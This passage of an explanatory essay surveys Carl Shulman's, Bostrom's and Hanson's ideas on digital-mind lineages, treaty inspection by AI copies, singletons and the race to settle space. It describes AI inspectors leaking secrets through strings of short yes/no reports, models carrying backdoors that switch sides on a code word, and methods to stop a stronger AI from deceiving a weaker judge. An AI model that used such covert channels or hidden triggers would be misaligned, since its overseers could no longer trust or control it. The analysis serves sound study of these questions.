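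Shulman did not think that ending a copy must always be a serious harm. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has imagined an AI built to fly a probe into the sun, which loves its mission and gladly dies for it. Schwitzgebel is torn but leans towards thinking that anyone who makes such a mind should make it want to survive. Shulman suspected that this was too parochial. Humans value their lives so highly because evolution had no way to replace them, whereas sterile social insects readily die for their relatives. He thought that a mind keeps most of what matters in survival if it has a backup and loses only a few moments of experience, and that death is bad largely because the victim wanted to live. By that standard, an officer who willingly gives up one day's memories loses rather little.

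But Shulman did not think willingness settles the question, because a designer can build it in. A company could program an AI to send back every dollar and vote as the company wishes, then give it property and the vote. A designer could also make a mind that seeks out painful experiences while part of it strongly objects. And the experiments might destroy some minds that wanted to go on living before anyone learns how to make truly willing ones.

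Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent, but that consent does not reliably protect it. They give the example of an unusually compliant individual who copies itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" because such workers are in demand. Something very similar happens in Hanson's story of the lawyers and in Shulman's own account of superorganisms, where a few willing originals are enough to fill the economy. Bostrom and Shulman do not generally object to giving AIs particular motives, but they tentatively suggest that people should avoid making minds that will probably have miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

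Shulman's tests make consent still harder to interpret. If an officer comes to resent her deletion, the examiners will call this value drift and reject any saved state that tends to produce such officers. The remaining officers will all consent, but their consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar filter for beliefs, in which the institution may modify a system that doubts its founding principles. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods could suppress changes that come from reflection, which they hope many people would want to keep.

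Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of some early AI systems so that society can compensate them once it is safe to do so. A lineage could do the same for its police officers by storing each one's final state instead of deleting it. Keeping only the state saved in the morning would not be enough, because restarting it would bring back an officer who had never worked the shift.

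## How agreements could limit copying and the race for space

Superorganisms can trust their own members but have no reason to trust each other. Shulman imagines two rival states, each governed by copies from a different lineage. Both would be safer if neither developed a dangerous technology, but each suspects that the other would sign a treaty and develop the technology in secret. Inspections would help, but foreign inspectors allowed into a government's laboratories might also be spies. Shulman proposes using inspectors whom each side can test beforehand and who forget what they have seen.

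### Joint inspection teams

Each state supplies copies of its own tested members to every inspection team, so neither has to rely on the other's inspectors. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. The inspectors examine incoming sensor data together, and they observe and test everyone in both states for violations. Each inspector also has a separate way to alert the outside world, so neither state's inspectors can silence the other's.

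To prevent spying, the inspectors may send only short, public messages. A short message leaves little room for a code, and B can read whatever A's inspector sends home. Regular resets erase what the inspectors have learned about B's defences. Shulman would let the coalition use this information only to punish a violation.

An inspector could leak a secret through a series of very short reports. Thirty-six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any hundred-metre square on Earth, and a daily report of "violation" or "no violation" provides one such answer. Resets make this much harder, because the inspector would have to rediscover the secret each day and follow a code it learned before its lineage saved its state. Every false alarm would also start an inquiry. Still, the treaty would have to limit how often inspectors report as well as how much each report can contain.

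Bostrom and Shulman later applied the idea to privately owned computers. They argue that a society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, since an owner could otherwise secretly imprison or abuse one there. An inspector with full access could report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of the inspection, to protect legitimately private information. This works better when the inspector finds nothing, because an inspector who has forgotten the evidence can't testify about it. If one party's inspector reports a crime and the other's disagrees, somebody must have kept a record or must send a second team. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

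More lineages could join on the same terms, and Shulman thought that scaling up these methods could unite them in a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that a singleton be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, so a treaty against one weapon would not be enough. Inspectors can detect threats, but someone must also be able to stop them. In a coalition of ten equal members, nine can act against one, but if a single member owns most of the hardware, the others may learn of its violation and be unable to stop it.

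Punishment is also harder when the members of an offending group don't mind dying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals, or whoever created its members. They add that a group spread over several countries could survive action by any one country.

### Trusting the software

An advantage of Shulman's scheme is that each state relies on minds it has tested itself, so only the program around them has to satisfy both states. But publishing the program's source code might not be enough. Interviewing Shulman for 80,000 Hours in 2024, Rob Wiblin suggested that rivals could trust an AI model if both could inspect everything that went into it. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have deliberately slipped vulnerabilities into open-source projects, and even a record of every change to the code and every meeting of its programmers would not necessarily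 reveal such vulnerabilities. Such records would still help, because a cheat would have more chances to make a mistake.

AI systems may also contain backdoors, hidden features that let somebody who knows the secret take control. A model can behave normally for years and then switch sides when it receives a particular code word. A state that bought AI inspectors, soldiers or advisers from a foreign company could not reliably rule this out. Shulman urged governments to invest in research on the problem, partly because they should have the same worry about their own contractors.

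Bostrom and Shulman consider a simpler arrangement than a team from both sides, in which the rivals rely on a single AI, a "treaty bot", to enforce their agreement. The rivals could build the bot together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side can't detect a subtle trap laid by the other. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. This protects the side more likely to be fooled, provided that side can build a good enough bot.

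In the 2024 interview with Wiblin, Shulman expected it to become easier for countries to get AI advice they can trust once the technology matures, because each could then train its own adviser from textbook knowledge. The problem is harder early on, when one country is well ahead. The country behind can't judge the leader's systems, and the leader won't hand them over because they give it bargaining power. As a partial remedy, Shulman suggested that the weaker country's AI could cross-examine the stronger one's under strict rules, such as stating hypotheses before an experiment and conducting the experiment on camera. This could help because checking an argument can be easier than finding it. If researchers can find rules under which even a stronger model can't deceive a weaker judge, the weaker country could learn a good deal from a system it doesn't trust.

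### Reaching agreement in time

Competing lineages have a strong reason to want an agreement, because even a small lag in productivity can ruin a lineage, which pushes each one to try risky changes to its own software. Shulman gave the hypothetical example of an alteration that makes workers more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. If one lineage adopts it and prospers, the others may have to follow. He thought it plausible that emulations would try to form a singleton to escape this pressure, if they could solve the coordination problems before they dispersed into space.

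But the same competitive pressure acts on emulations while they negotiate. Shulman acknowledges that by the time they reach agreement, their values may have changed so much that humans would think everything worth preserving had been lost. The singleton would then protect the wrong values. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would double about thirty-five times during two years of talks. Running fast would speed up the emulations' negotiations, but also their experiments on themselves.

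Shulman's remedy is to select, test and cultivate the first emulations so that they are benevolent. These would form the first superorganisms, and then the singleton, before their values had moved far from ours. Whoever did this would need enough control over the first emulations to choose them carefully, and enough of a lead to stay ahead of less scrupulous rivals. The benevolent emulations would also have to resist the risky alterations until the treaty took effect. Shulman offers this remedy as the best we might do, and doesn't estimate its chances.

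In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses superorganisms and treaties as ways a singleton could still form if the arrival of machine intelligence leaves several powers standing. A second technological leap might also give one power a decisive advantage over the rest. Superorganisms could make large organisations more efficient, because copies with a common goal would waste less effort than members who pursue their own interests. Or the powers could unite by treaty, which would let them avoid wars and arms races and settle space without a scramble. Bostrom cautions that large gains from cooperation do not guarantee that it will happen.

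One obstacle is that a power that expects to win a war has little reason to share. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning everything, and B puts its own chance at 40%. If the war would destroy nothing, no division satisfies both, since they want 120% between them. If it would destroy a quarter of the prize, A should accept 60% of the original prize and B 30%, so a deal is possible. Bostrom and Shulman think that AI could help rivals judge their own strength more accurately, but they are less confident that it would help with bargaining than with enforcement. They also note that better coordination within smaller groups can obstruct coordination at higher levels, as when companies form a cartel to resist regulation. A world of superorganisms could therefore form a few very cohesive blocs and no singleton.

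Shulman took a similar view of timing when he discussed AI with Wiblin. He preferred a binding international deal to control the pace of progress around the time that AI automates AI research, when a few extra months would matter most. The next best outcome was a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety rather than two. The worst was a close race among companies. He had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought a voluntary pause so early would do less good and would give an advantage to whoever ignored it.

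### What an agreement would limit

A singleton would not automatically end Malthusian competition, since its members could still multiply until they were poor. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 whether a Malthusian state is inevitable in the long run, Shulman said that living things generally expand until something such as hunger, disease or one another stops them, but that a civilisation could set collective rules against reproducing as fast as possible. Today's low human birth rates would not prevent a Malthusian state once AIs can copy themselves, because one willing copier can fill all the available room, as with Hanson's lawyers.

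Shulman gave the example of a basic income paid equally to every mind and funded by a tax on natural resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fund can support a million minds at subsistence and that a thousand share it at first, so each gets a thousand times what it needs. If they all copy themselves, after ten doublings there are 1,024,000 minds and each one's income has fallen to about subsistence. If only one copies itself, this takes about twenty doublings, and the other 999 end up as poor as its copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that with digital minds, a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run.

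One of the alternatives Shulman discussed was to give people separate endowments. Somebody with enough to support a thousand minds could then divide it among a thousand copies while her neighbour stayed rich. Copying would impoverish only the copier's own descendants, though they would have had no say. This arrangement also requires secure property. If war is still possible, people have to spend some of their resources on defence instead of population or comfort.

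The law could instead require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum endowment. If the minimum were a hundred times subsistence, the same owner could create nine others, give each a tenth of the estate, and keep a tenth for herself. Each share would be exactly the minimum, so the estate would never hold more than ten minds. The objection is that the law would forbid lives well worth living. Shulman pointed out that a prospective mind might have a far better standard of living than ours, and that banning it merely because it would lower the average would infringe on people's autonomy.

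Jurisdictions could also make different choices, some having many members with fewer resources each and others having fewer members with more. This would respect the widest range of preferences, but it conflicts with continuous worldwide redistribution, because the crowded jurisdictions would keep drawing on the others' wealth. Shulman left the choice to politics, but his answer implies that an agreement would not have to set one birth rate for everybody. If it protected each jurisdiction from conquest and from unlimited claims on its income, Malthusian conditions in one place would not have to spread to the rest.

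That works only for resources that someone already owns. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the vast majority of future resources are in outer space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. A society that reached them first could grow until other societies were powerless. They recommend adding to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict.

### Burning the cosmic commons

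Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models what would happen if nobody enforced property rights in unoccupied star systems. Colonists send out "seeds", which settle new systems, gather resources and launch seeds of their own. Whoever arrives first keeps the system. If a colony launches N seeds and one in M survives the journey, it founds N/M new colonies on average.

Suppose N/M is ten at the front of the expansion. Colonists there have enough margin to launch sooner with fewer seeds, or to send seeds farther at greater risk, and some will do so and pull ahead. Their descendants then make up the front, and the process repeats until N/M falls to one. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches will found another colony. Anyone who sets resources aside for another purpose falls behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and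 leaves the slow-burning trunks. Shulman cited this in 2010 as a reason to form a singleton before dispersal, because resources that could have supported vast numbers of good lives would go into travelling faster.

Agreement within one region would not solve the problem. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson argued that the members of a coordinated region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Wei Dai suggested that they might need to race only at the region's borders and could leave its interior alone. Hanson doubted that this would last but said that someone would have to work out a model.

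The home system also could not impose an agreement later. Hanson (2008) explains in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that while the home economy is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once technology stops improving, nobody can catch up with colonists who left early and travel at close to the speed limit.

### Whether good lives can wait

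In 2012 Shulman argued that the race would do much less harm than this suggests. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy and interesting lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they postpone the good lives until the expansion ends. Their probes need to carry only one extra instruction, to start creating such lives later or to obey orders that follow behind. A probe already carries an enormous amount of data, so the instruction might add a billionth to its storage. Storage is a small part of the whole probe, so he put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

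10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years,

which is much less than the distance between neighbouring stars. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter more.

The argument works only if reachable space is limited. If unclaimed galaxies went on for a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would enclose them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after a few billion light-years. The number of generations also matters, because selection acts each time colonists launch new seeds. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops, which take many generations, with long-range settlement, which takes few. *Relativistic Colonization* reports Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that one solar system could send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Probes would still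 have to spread from star to star within each galaxy, but the total would be far fewer generations than Hanson's model needs.

The instruction must also stay intact over time. Shulman relied on error-correcting codes, which make accidental mutation much rarer than in living things. One reader objected that a few mutants at the front could still outcompete the rest and take it over. Error correction also doesn't stop a mind from changing its goals on reflection, so Shulman's Eudaimonians need the same stable values as his superorganisms.

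A reader who appears to be Hanson accepted that the strategy could work for settlers who controlled a large share of the front at the start, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reply was that building self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. A further comment, for which Shulman thanked "Robin", cited the 2008 chapter, where Hanson had reached a partly similar conclusion. He wrote that competition selects only weakly against leaving behind a few colonists, who could turn the burnt regions from "dead and empty to lively and full". However, he expected the choice of who stayed to be somewhat arbitrary, so they would not necessarily lead good lives.

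Finally, the Eudaimonians have to hold the systems they settle. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed system could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, though he allowed that weapons able to destroy it from a distance might be practical. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said he didn't know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. He said an attacker who spent a thousand years of a star's energy output to capture another star could hold it for a billion years and gain a million times the energy spent. Defenders might use up the star's energy before the attacker arrived, which would deter conquest but also destroy much of what the Eudaimonians were saving.

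If these assumptions hold, the 2012 argument makes the cosmic commons a much weaker reason for a singleton. Settlers who value good lives would not disappear, and if they began with half the front they could keep about half of what remained. But keeping up with the Locusts means burning resources as they do, at least in the early stages. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy but adds less than 1% to the speed. Shulman expected the waste to decline as unclaimed space ran out, because there would be less left to gain from faster probes. A singleton could avoid the race altogether and would not have to share with Locusts.

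The argument also assumes that the civilisation still wants good lives when its first probes leave. In 2010 Shulman feared that competition at home might have changed the emulations' values by then, and patience in space can't restore the original ones. The case for an early agreement therefore depends more on the years before departure than his 2010 paper suggested.
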